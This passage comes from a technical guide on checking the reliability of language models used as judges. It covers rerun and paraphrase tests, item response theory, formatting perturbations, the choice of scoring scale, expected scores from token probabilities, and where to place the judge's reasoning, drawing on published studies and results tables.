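With three or more answers to the same question, the developer can also check *transitivity*, which means that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test suite that checks transitivity and the stability of pairwise preferences without human labels.

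### Why repeatability is not correctness

Rerunning a judge detects only errors that vary from run to run, so it misses a fixed preference for the first answer or a misunderstanding of the rubric.

A judge can give consistent verdicts without being accurate. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly identical test-retest reliability (0.979 and 0.978), but their kappas against the correct labels were 0.289 and 0.841.

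A rerun test can't show that a judge is good, but it can rule one out, because poor repeatability limits accuracy. If two runs give different pass/fail verdicts on 20% of items, one of the runs must be wrong on each of those items, so their average accuracy can't exceed 90%.

### Rewording the prompt

In a paraphrase test, the developer writes several versions of the instructions with the same meaning and runs each on the same items. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used four versions: the original, one with typos in five important words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. They kept the changes small because they consider a prompt with a rewritten structure to be a new measuring instrument, which needs its own test.

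Adding rules is a larger change that can affect how a judge applies the existing ones. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked judges whether an answer broke a given rule, then whether it broke any rule in a larger set containing that one. In one case, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old, without suggesting they consult a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked OpenAI's whole Model Spec. In almost all such contradictions, the judge was more lenient with the larger set, and contradictions increased with the number of rules for every model tested. Prompting for structured reasoning did not reliably help. A developer with a long rubric should therefore check some items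 against one rule at a time and compare the verdicts with those from the full rubric.

### What item response theory adds

Choi and colleagues analyzed their paraphrase test with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. An exam score depends on both the student's ability and the difficulty of the questions, and the method estimates the two separately. They treated the answers being judged as the students and the four versions of the prompt as the exam questions.

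The model assumes that each answer j has a hidden quality θ_j, which is the same for all four prompts. The probability that the judge gives it a score of at least k under prompt p is:

```
P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p × (θ_j − β_pk)))
```

The threshold β_pk is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of scoring k or more. The discrimination α_p measures how sharply the judge separates answers on either side of that threshold. For example, if α is 2 and the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5, an answer with a quality of 1.0 has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4.

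From the fitted model, the researchers calculated two measures:

- **Prompt consistency (C_V)** is based on how tightly each score groups answers of similar quality. For each prompt, they calculated the variance in θ among answers with the same score and averaged it over the scores. C_V is the standard deviation of these four averages divided by their mean. Averages of 0.28, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.32 give a C_V of about 0.05. Lower is better, and the researchers accept values up to 0.10.
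- **Marginal reliability (ρ)** is the share of variation in the estimated qualities that reflects differences between answers rather than uncertainty in the estimates. At 0.7, the researchers' minimum, 30% of the variation is measurement error.

Both measures can miss problems with a judge. If one wording made the judge score every answer exactly one point lower, the same answers would still be grouped together and C_V would not change, so the developer should also compare the raw scores. Marginal reliability counts anything the judge consistently rewards as quality, so a judge that consistently preferred long answers could have a high ρ.

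The study tested seven judges from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, all at temperature 0. None met both thresholds on every criterion. On image-judging tasks, marginal reliability (ρ) was high, at 0.80 to 0.96, although C_V ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. Despite this high reliability, the judges' image scores had almost no correlation with human scores, compared with correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 on text tasks.

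The researchers then changed the prompts for TopicalChat, a chatbot dialogue dataset with five criteria. The averages below cover six judges and exclude GPT-4o-mini, which reacted differently.

| Prompt | Average C_V | Average ρ | Judge-criterion combinations meeting both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.23 | 0.71 | 2 of 30 |
| Detailed instructions | 0.16 | 0.71 | 5 of 30 |
| Detailed instructions and chain-of-thought | 0.15 | 0.73 | 11 of 30 |

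Detailed instructions made these judges less sensitive to wording but did not raise ρ. The evidence for chain-of-thought prompting, which the researchers recommend for further gains, is weaker than they suggest. It helped Llama 4 Maverick most, cutting its average C_V from 0.16 to 0.06, but raised the average for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Qwen3 model. For GPT-4o-mini, C_V rose on all five criteria, and the average increased from 0.15 to 0.33. When GPT-4o-mini is included, chain-of-thought prompting slightly raises the overall average C_V.

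The researchers also replaced the 3-point scales used for three of the criteria with 5-point and 7-point scales. The figures are again averages for the six judges.

| Scale | Average C_V | Average ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 5 points | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 7 points | 0.25 | 0.93 |

Moving from a 3-point to a 5-point scale improved both measures, while a 7-point scale gave no further gain in ρ and lost the gain in C_V. Part of the rise in ρ probably comes from the scale itself, because a score out of 5 carries more information about an answer than a score out of 3, and that part doesn't show that the judges became more accurate.

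### Changing format or length

The last test alters the answer rather than the judge's prompt. The developer changes its layout, rewords it, or makes it longer or shorter without adding or removing facts. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe free software from the research organization RAND that automates this. It can make these changes:

- **Format:** add or remove blank lines, insert extra spaces within lines, or indent lines.
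- **Paraphrase:** reword the answer while keeping its meaning.
- **Length:** write a longer and a shorter version with the same facts.
- **No change:** submit identical copies, to measure random variation.
- **Label flip:** rewrite the answer so that it clearly breaks the rubric. Here, the verdict should change.
- **Target scores:** write new answers meant to earn each score on the scale.
- **Agent transcripts:** edit the record of an AI agent's multi-step task so that it breaks or satisfies the rubric.

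The label flip is an essential control, since a judge that passed everything would otherwise look perfectly stable.

In the published experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the altered versions and Gemini 3 Pro checked them, with human review. The researchers tested four judges on ten items from each of three datasets: FORTRESS and HarmBench, which require yes/no safety verdicts, and PERSUADE, a set of student essays scored from 1 to 6. They also used 16 agent transcripts for each of the two tests on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks. The table shows how often each judge gave the expected verdict, averaged over the tests.

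| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS | 69.4% | 70.0% | 63.5% | 78.8% |
| HarmBench | 60.5% | 62.3% | 62.3% | 73.9% |
| PERSUADE | 37.3% | 48.4% | 53.2% | 52.6% |
| AgentHarm | 81.3% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 90.6% | 81.3% | 90.6% |

Opus 4.5 was the judge on AgentHarm because Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning often contradicted the score it returned. Opus recognized 15 of the 16 transcripts edited to satisfy the rubric but only 11 of the 16 edited to break it. On FORTRESS, the four judges together gave the expected verdict on only half of the label flips.

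Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes disrupt judges more than rewording does. Their results for unchanged copies undermine this.

| Benchmark | Unchanged copies | Format changes (average of three) | Paraphrase | Longer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS | 83.3% | 78.3% | 57.5% | 65.0% |
| HarmBench | 68.2% | 55.6% | 71.7% | 76.7% |
| PERSUADE | 37.5% | 42.5% | 60.0% | 42.5% |

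On PERSUADE, the judges did worse on unchanged essays than on reformatted ones, so formatting can't explain the low scores there. On FORTRESS, rewording lowered scores more than reformatting did. Only the HarmBench results fit the conclusion. The experiment compares each verdict with an expected label, not with the same judge's verdict on the original answer, so its scores combine ordinary grading errors with the effect of the change. With ten items, a single item moves a judge's result by ten points. A developer using the software should compare the judge's verdicts on the original and changed answers, and use far more items.

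*Judging the Judges* (Soumik) provides better evidence that presentation matters. It compared five judges on 375 specially constructed pairs and two public benchmarks. Style bias, mostly a preference for markdown formatting (headings, bold type and lists) over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while position bias was at most 0.04. The effect of length varied by judge. Llama and two Gemini models preferred expanded answers (0.24 to 0.44), Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). Averaging over several judges could hide these opposite preferences. When one answer was cut off partway, the judges chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time, so they could still recognize missing content.

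### Two validation checklists

Norman and colleagues turned their results into five steps to complete before using a judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat the chance-corrected figure as the main one.
2. Judge every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Measure test-retest reliability over at least three runs at temperature 0, with caching off.
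4. Test on at least two benchmarks, one with preference labels and one with correctness labels.
5. If test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

Step 5 catches Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It would miss MiniMax M2.7 because the model's position bias was small, even though its verdict changed on 18.1% of swapped pairs. Adding the flip rate to step 2 would catch it too.

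*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on audit guidance that Google issued in October 2026. The guidance covers repeated runs, comparison with human experts, and the use of several judges.

| Check | Norman and colleagues | Google's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | At least three | Yes, with the variance of the scores |
| Chance-corrected agreement with humans | Yes | Yes |
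| Order swap | Yes | Warns of position bias, but not one of the three parts |
| Second benchmark | Yes | No |
| Separate judge for each criterion | No | Yes |
| Second judge model | No | Yes |

According to Google, large swings between runs suggest that the rubric is too ambiguous, but the model can also cause them. In *Rating Roulette*, Llama 3.1 had a self-agreement of 0.33 and Qwen3-32B had 0.79 with the same SummaC prompt. Trying a second model before rewriting the rubric would help distinguish the two causes.

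Google advises giving each criterion its own judge so that polished writing doesn't raise the scores for unrelated qualities. Liao and colleagues found that judges overlooked violations when they checked many rules at once, which is another reason to separate the criteria. The advice to compare at least two models is less useful when the models share a weakness, because they will agree on the same wrong verdict. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Neither checklist includes a paraphrase or formatting test, so a developer who follows both would still need to add them.

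## Choosing a scoring scale

The scale limits which verdicts a judge can give. If the library chatbot gets a loan period right but the number of renewals wrong, a pass/fail judge has to mark the whole answer right or wrong, while a judge with three labeled levels can place it in the middle.

| Scale | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Whether the answer meets the standard | How far above or below the standard it is |
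| A few labeled levels | Broad differences, each with a stated meaning | Differences within a level |
| 0 to 10 | Smaller differences | Clear meanings, since few rubrics describe all 11 scores |
| 0 to 100 | In principle, very small differences | In practice, much of this detail, since judges use few of the values |
| −3 to 3 | Direction and strength, with a neutral midpoint | Nothing compared with 1 to 7, but the negative numbers can cause errors |
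| Comparison of two answers | Which answer is better, even if they are close | How much better it is, and whether either is good |

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found larger errors with the centered scale, which looks natural for sentiment, than with 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. The difference was mainly on toxicity.

A finer scale may not distinguish answers better, because a judge may use only a few of the available scores. Suppose a judge scoring from 0 to 100 gives 85 to 40% of answers, 90 to 35% and 95 to 25%. Two randomly chosen answers will tie 34.5% of the time (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25²). If a judge used all five levels of a 1-to-5 scale equally, they would tie only 20% of the time.

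### Why judges bunch their scores

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate news summaries from 1 to 100. In 64,000 ratings, the models almost never gave scores from 1 to 60, and they gave 90 and 95 far more often than nearby scores such as 92.

Scores also bunch on short scales. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that DeepSeek-V3 gave 5 out of 5 to more than half of the answers in one dataset, while GPT-4o favored 4. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), which used 26 judges to grade Thai bar-exam essays, a Haiku model effectively used only two values on the scale.

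Some bunching is correct, because most scores should be high if most answers are good. The human ratings for consistency on SummEval, for example, are mostly high. A developer should therefore compare the judge's scores with human scores for the same items rather than expect an even spread.

One possible cause is a built-in preference for certain numbers. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measured this by asking five small open models for random numbers. Llama 3.1 8B favored the highest numbers, Gemma 2 9B favored both ends of the range, and Qwen2.5 14B often chose 1. These preferences changed with the range and with the judging task described in the prompt.

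The researchers then corrected each judge's scores by raising the probability of numbers it rarely chose when picking at random and lowering the probability of those it chose often. With the task description included, the average rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.34 to 0.38 for summaries and from 0.62 to 0.72 for sentence similarity. Most of the gain for sentence similarity came from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47.

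Number preferences can't be the whole explanation, though. When rating helpfulness from 0 to 4, four of the five judges gave most answers a 3, a number they had no strong preference for when picking at random. The correction made 3 even more likely.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, found further evidence of this mismatch by calculating the exact probability that open models would choose each number when asked for a random one. Instruction tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, made the choices less even in all 15 pairs of models. But the tuned models almost never chose multiples of 10, whereas the judges in the study by Stureborg and colleagues favored 70, 80 and 90. Judges may instead be imitating human grading. Stureborg and colleagues note that academic graders also rarely give scores below 60, and that people favor round numbers too.

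Changing the score range can itself change the scores a judge gives. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) reports this effect in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models that rated summaries. Models from the same family had similar biases, so Fujinuma used one model's probabilities to offset another's bias. This raised the average correlation with human scores by up to 11.7% in relative terms.

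### Pass/fail or graded scores

The evidence is mixed on whether LLM judges repeat pass/fail verdicts more consistently than graded scores. In *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024) had GPT-3.5 and four open 7B models score 1,000 items for each of four criteria, five times per item. They used four scales: yes/no, five worded levels from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", 1 to 5, and 1 to 10. Every model except Mistral was less consistent on yes/no and on the worded levels than on the numerical scales. Yes/no verdicts also agreed poorly with the same model's scores from 1 to 10.

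Krippendorff's alpha probably explains part of this, because it penalizes small changes on a numerical scale only slightly. An answer close to the pass mark can therefore lower consistency much more on the yes/no scale, even if the judge is equally unsure on both. The models are also several generations old.

More recent work favors yes/no verdicts on narrow questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that Mallinar and colleagues split graded rubrics into small yes/no criteria, kept the most relevant ones for each question, and significantly improved agreement between raters. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from 2025, uses 48,562 yes/no criteria written by physicians. For the library chatbot, "Is the loan period correct?" and "Is the number of renewals correct?" would replace a single accuracy score. Adding up the answers still gives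 partial credit. But this approach changes the questions as well as the scale, so this work does not show that yes/no scoring is better for the same question.

*PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use long-term memories, compared rubrics with 5 to 10 points. Three judges (DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5-Air and Grok-4-Fast) scored 30 samples and agreed with each other most often on the 5-point rubric. But fewer levels also make chance agreement more likely, since two judges scoring at random would match 20% of the time on 5 points and 10% on 10 points. The test also did not compare the judges' scores with people's. The benchmark uses a 3-point scale for a simpler criterion with three natural outcomes (failure, partial success and success). The number of levels should depend partly on how many outcomes the rubric can clearly describe, even though Choi and colleagues got better results with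 five points than with three.

### Six judges and twelve people on three scales

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, using 25 items from each of six benchmarks. Twelve graduate students scored all 150 items on each scale, generally in sessions at least a week apart. Six LLM judges scored the same items with reasoning mode off and the temperature set to 1: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral 7B.

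People and models could give fractional scores on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the study compares the scales' numerical ranges, not how many levels they have. For each item, the researchers separately averaged the twelve human scores and the six model scores, then calculated the absolute-agreement ICC between the two sets of averages.

| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
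| All 150 | **0.853** | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | **0.928** |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | **0.862** | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice (moral dilemmas) | **0.891** | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval (summaries) | **0.582** | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | **0.565** | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 0.517 | **0.570** | 0.470 |

The average gap between the human and model scores was 11.1% of the range on the 0-to-5 scale, 12.2% on the 0-to-10 scale and 11.5% on the 0-to-100 scale. The 0-to-5 scale had the highest ICC on four of the six benchmarks, while 0 to 10 had the highest on MT-Bench and 0 to 100 had the highest on STS-B.

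Agreement on open-ended tasks was weaker than the result for all 150 items suggests. On SummEval, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench, the ICC was below 0.6 on every scale. The human averages on these benchmarks were fairly reliable, but on SummEval and MT-Bench the LLM judges disagreed with each other much more than the human raters did. Changing the scale is therefore unlikely to fix a judge that does poorly on such a task.

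Developers who change the scale also can't assume that new scores will be comparable with old ones, even after converting both to a common range. In a separate test on 5,497 items, Li, Zhao and colleagues rescaled each judge's scores to run from 0 to 1 and compared them across the three ranges. Average agreement (ICC) was 0.958 on MoralChoice but only 0.740 on MT-Bench, where Mistral's was 0.479.

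### Is 0 to 5 a general rule?

The 0 to 5 scale did better than the 0 to 10 scale fairly consistently. It did better on five of the six benchmarks and for each of the six judges, although Mistral's difference was only 0.004. It also did better in all eight results from a follow-up that ran Llama and Gemini at four temperatures.

The advantage of the 0-to-5 scale over 0 to 100 is much weaker. GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek did better on 0 to 5, Gemini and Mistral did slightly or clearly better on 0 to 100, and Llama tied. The overall gap of 0.013 is also small next to the effect of temperature, which moved Gemini's ICC on the 0-to-100 scale between 0.704 and 0.784.

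Twenty-five items are too few to show which scale is best for a single benchmark. The study reports no confidence intervals, but an ICC of 0.57 from 25 items has a rough 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.8. Comparing scales on the same items reduces this uncertainty, but the 0.053 gap in the MT-Bench exception could still easily be due to chance.

The human raters may also have contributed to the poor result for 0 to 10. Agreement among the six men was 0.904 on 0 to 5 but 0.836 on 0 to 10, while agreement among the women barely changed. The LLM judges agreed with each other slightly more on 0 to 10 than on 0 to 5. A different group of twelve raters might have produced a smaller gap between the two scales.

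None of the six judges was released in 2026, and the results do not cover judges that reason before scoring. Averaging six judges also removes errors that a developer using one judge would still see. On the 0-to-5 scale, GPT-4o's ICC was 0.816 and Mistral's was 0.596, so the choice of judge mattered far more than the choice among these three scales.

An older experiment supports using a ten-point scale. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 score SummEval summaries in whole numbers and measured the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between its scores and human scores.

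| Scale | One score per summary | Average of ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Moving from 1–5 to 1–10 doubles the number of available scores when only whole numbers are allowed, but Li, Zhao and colleagues allowed fractions on both scales. Constant offsets also lower the absolute-agreement ICC but do not affect rank correlation. A developer who needs only a ranking may benefit from ten levels. When a fixed score decides what passes, 0 to 5 is a reasonable first choice, but the developer should test it against at least one alternative on their own labeled items.

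### Score direction, labels and rubric order

LLM judges associate high numbers with good answers. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and left the criteria unchanged. They converted the reversed scores back (on a 1-to-5 scale, by subtracting them from 6) and compared them with the original scores. They also ran the original scale twice to measure how much scores vary between runs on the same scale.

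Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the scoring scale lowered judges' agreement with their own scores in 34 of 35 combinations. On SummEval, GPT-4o-mini repeated its own score 90.1% of the time on the original scale but matched it only 65.2% of the time on the reversed one. Gemma 4 31B fell from 97.7% to 80.8%, and GPT-5.4 from 86.2% to 81.9%. The effect was usually smallest when the judge could check a summary's facts against the source text.

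Averaging the original and converted scores raised the correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations, by up to 0.040, and raised accuracy on answer pairs in 17 of 21. Some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from breaking ties, because the average of two whole numbers can fall halfway between them. But averaging doubles the cost, and a developer who can afford only one run should keep the usual direction, with higher numbers for better answers.

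Li, Dou and colleagues changed other details of a 1-to-5 rubric. They listed the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, and replaced the numbers with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals. The judges were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small 24B, all at temperature 0. The table shows the rank correlation with human scores on two datasets of chatbot answers, averaged over the five judges.

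| Rubric | BiGGen Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 1 to 5, in ascending order | 0.531 | 0.520 |
| Descending order | 0.548 | 0.522 |
| Random order | 0.531 | 0.505 |
| Letters | 0.527 | 0.520 |
| Roman numerals | 0.519 | 0.508 |

The paper recommends trying unconventional scoring formats, including letters and Roman numerals, but the average results support only descending order, and its benefit is small. Descending order improved all five judges on BiGGen Bench but only three on FLASK. Roman numerals helped GPT-4o slightly but hurt both Qwen models on both datasets.

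Reference answers had a larger effect. The researchers included a reference answer and its score in the prompt. When that score was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give the answer being judged a similar score. References worth 5 generally produced the best correlation with human scores, and they also reduced DeepSeek-V3's tendency to give most answers a 5. The source of the references may explain part of the difference, because those worth 5 came with the dataset, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote the lower-scoring ones. Still, a developer who includes one reference answer should choose one that deserves full marks.

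Scores can also influence each other when the judge gives several in one reply. Stureborg and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance together. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human raters. In a similar test with GPT-3.5, the correlation between its coherence scores and human ones fell from 0.400 when coherence came first to 0.368 when it came last. Asking for each score in a separate request avoids this problem but costs more.

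### Reading a score from the model's probabilities

A judge that replies "4" may have been almost certain of that score or nearly as likely to choose 5. The probabilities of the possible scores contain this information. Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 5:

| | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.20 |
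| Answer B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.70 |

The most likely score is 4 for both answers, so they tie. The *expected score* is the sum of each score times its probability:

```
Answer A: 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.30 = 4.20
Answer B: 3 × 0.35 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.05 = 3.70
```

This separates the answers without changing the rubric or running the judge again. The procedure has four steps:

1. Request the probabilities of the possible tokens at the point in the reply where the score appears. Services usually return them as logarithms.
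2. Keep only the valid scores, and combine different forms of the same score, such as "4" with and without a space before it.
3. Divide each probability by their total, so that they add up to 1.
4. Multiply each score by its probability and add the results.

Step 3 matters because the model may give some probability to words or punctuation. If 10% of the probability for answer A went to such tokens and the developer skipped this step, A's score would fall from 4.20 to 3.78, even though the relative probabilities of the possible scores had not changed.

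Scales with single-digit scores are easiest to use. A model may write 85 as two tokens, "8" and "5", so the probability of "8" at the first position combines the probabilities of the score 8 and the scores from 80 to 89. Ansari solved this problem by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a number by the probability that the model then stops.

An expected score isn't necessarily more accurate. If the judge is biased toward long answers, the probabilities it assigns to the scores will reflect that bias too. If it writes out its reasoning first, the probabilities show only how uncertain it is after that reasoning, and another run might reach a different conclusion.

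### What TrustJudge adds

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines expected scores with a finer scale. The judge gives a score out of 100, even when the final result is out of 5. The method then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, calculates the expected score and converts it to the original scale.

The published formula applies the exponential function to what the paper labels probabilities, which would give unlikely scores far too much weight. The paper's text describes converting the probabilities to logits (unnormalized log-probabilities) first, which gives the same result as dividing each probability by their total, as in step 3. The formula for converting the scale also omits the starting point. To convert a score s from 1–100 to 1–5, a developer can use 1 + (s − 1) × 4/99.

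The researchers took 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, and measured how often a judge's scores conflicted with its own pairwise verdicts. They compared TrustJudge with ordinary 1-to-5 scoring and with their version of G-Eval, an earlier method that uses expected scores but omits step 3.

| Judge | Ordinary scores | G-Eval | TrustJudge |
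|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.65% | 29.50% | 29.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.73% | 25.31% | 23.75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% |

Most of the improvement came from using probabilities, and TrustJudge's additions lowered conflicts by only another 0.4 to 1.6 points. Part of the improvement also comes from how conflicts are counted, because two answers with equal scores count as a conflict whenever one wins the pairwise comparison. Expected scores rarely tie, so they would avoid about half of these conflicts even if they ordered the previously tied answers at random.

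TrustJudge also uses probabilities for pairwise judging. It adds the probabilities of each outcome across both answer orders instead of counting contradictory verdicts as a tie. If answer A has a 70% chance of winning in one order and 45% in the other, while B has 25% and 50%, the totals are 1.15 for A and 0.75 for B, so A wins.

For GPT-4o, this method reduced logical contradictions within groups of four answers from 11.70% to 2.83%. Part of the drop is again due to fewer ties, because the contradictions included cases in which A tied with B and B tied with C, but A did not tie with C. The share of verdicts matching the human-checked labels rose less, from 78.67% to 81.51%.

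### When probabilities are unavailable

Many providers do not expose token probabilities. Stureborg and colleagues could not get them for OpenAI's best models in 2024, so they ran the judge ten times at temperature 1 and averaged the scores. In the example above, averaging ten runs per answer would put A ahead of B about 96% of the time, but it would cost ten times as much.

Averaging helped GPT-4 only on the 1-to-5 scale. The single scores came from runs at temperature 0 and the averaged scores from runs at a higher temperature, which may have canceled out some of the benefit. A developer whose judge does not accept a temperature setting can still average repeated runs, but this will separate tied answers only if the scores vary between runs. If the judge gives both answers a 4 every time, a pairwise comparison works better.

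## Asking the judge to reason before it gives a verdict

Each token in a language model's reply depends on the ones before it, so a judge that gives its score first can't base that score on written reasoning. Asking for reasoning first lets the judge check the answer before scoring it. For the library chatbot, it could write that the loan period is right but that the reference allows one renewal rather than two, and then choose a score of 2.

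In the 2023 MT-Bench study, GPT-4 accepted fewer wrong mathematics answers when Zheng and colleagues told it to solve the problem first. But in the later alt-test study by Calderon and colleagues, chain-of-thought prompting did not bring any combination of judge and dataset up to the pass mark. The results differ partly because researchers use the same name for several techniques.

### Four techniques with similar names

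| Technique | What the judge writes | How it can affect the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the score | Reasoning about this answer, then a score | The score depends on the reasoning |
| Explanation after the score | A score, then the reasons for it | The reasons come too late to change the score |
| Fixed evaluation steps | Often only a score, because the steps are in the prompt | The steps point to what matters, but the judge may not work through them in writing |
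| Built-in reasoning | Reasoning in a separate, often hidden block, then whatever the prompt requests | The score depends on reasoning that the prompt did not request |

The first two are easy to mix up when the judge replies in JSON, because the order of the fields decides which one the developer gets:

```
{"reasoning": "...", "score": 2}    reasoning before the score
{"score": 2, "reasoning": "..."}    explanation after the score
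```

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 30 models with the verdict before the reasoning and with the reasoning before the verdict. Putting the verdict first gave slightly worse results on average, especially with smaller models. The order should matter less for a reasoning model, which reasons before it writes either.

An explanation written after the score can still help someone audit the judge, but it may not show what produced the score. Even an explanation written first can fail to match the verdict. Biskupski and Kleber read a sample of explanations from three judges and rated as high quality up to 98% of those from GPT-4o and the reasoning model QwQ 32B, and 80% to 86% of those from Qwen2.5 7B. The small model's explanations were often too general or did not fit its verdict.

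### G-Eval and the first doubts

In G-Eval, the best-known early method, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and a criterion such as coherence, and had it write a list of steps for judging that criterion. They put the same list into the prompt for every item, and GPT-4 returned only a score. Because GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities, they sampled 20 scores per item at temperature 1 to estimate the probabilities, then calculated an expected score. They called the list a chain of thought, although GPT-4 wrote no reasoning about the particular item it was judging.

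On SummEval, G-Eval's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, higher than earlier automatic metrics. Without the evaluation steps, the correlation was still 0.500, so most of the method's success came from GPT-4 itself.

In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) tested the parts of the method separately, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, on SummEval and a set of chatbot dialogues. The generated steps did not always improve the match with human ratings. Having the judge give only a number made the match worse, and asking it to explain its rating improved the match consistently.

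Asking for an explanation after the rating also helped, which is hard to account for if the benefit comes from reasoning before the rating. Chiang and Lee suggested that a model that has to explain its rating afterwards may choose one that is easier to explain, and that such ratings are closer to human ones. Their result is a reason to avoid number-only prompts, at least with GPT-3.5, but it does not show that reasoning improved the judge's ratings.

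### How written reasoning narrows the score probabilities

Written reasoning can also remove information that a developer needs for an expected score, because the score probabilities then depend on the particular reasoning the judge happened to write. Over many runs, the probability of a score s is an average over all the reasoning texts r that the judge might write:

```
P(s) = sum over r of P(r) × P(s given r)
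```

A single run shows only P(s given r) for one reasoning text. Suppose that in 60% of runs the judge calls the chatbot's mistake about renewals minor and gives a 4 out of 5, and in the other 40% it calls the mistake serious and gives a 2. The average over many runs is 3.2. In any one run, however, the score comes after reasoning that already calls the mistake minor or serious, so nearly all the probability falls on 4 or on 2.

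Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this effect by having GPT-4o and three small open models judge answer pairs from RewardBench and MT-Bench, with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. When GPT-4o scored each RewardBench answer separately on a scale of 1 to 9, its probability distribution over scores had an average standard deviation of 0.82 points without the explanation and 0.31 with it.

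The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when the researchers used expected values instead of the most likely verdict. In pointwise judging, the answer with the higher expected score counted as the judge's choice. Prometheus 2 is a model trained specifically to judge.

| Judge | Pointwise, with reasoning | Pointwise, without | Pairwise, with reasoning | Pairwise, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
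| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

Removing the reasoning improved pointwise accuracy for all four judges, by 6.5 points on average, but nearly all of that gain came from the three small models. When the researchers used the most likely score instead of the expected score, the gain fell to 1.4 points, and GPT-4o did slightly worse without reasoning. So the warning against asking for reasoning first applies mainly to developers who calculate expected scores.

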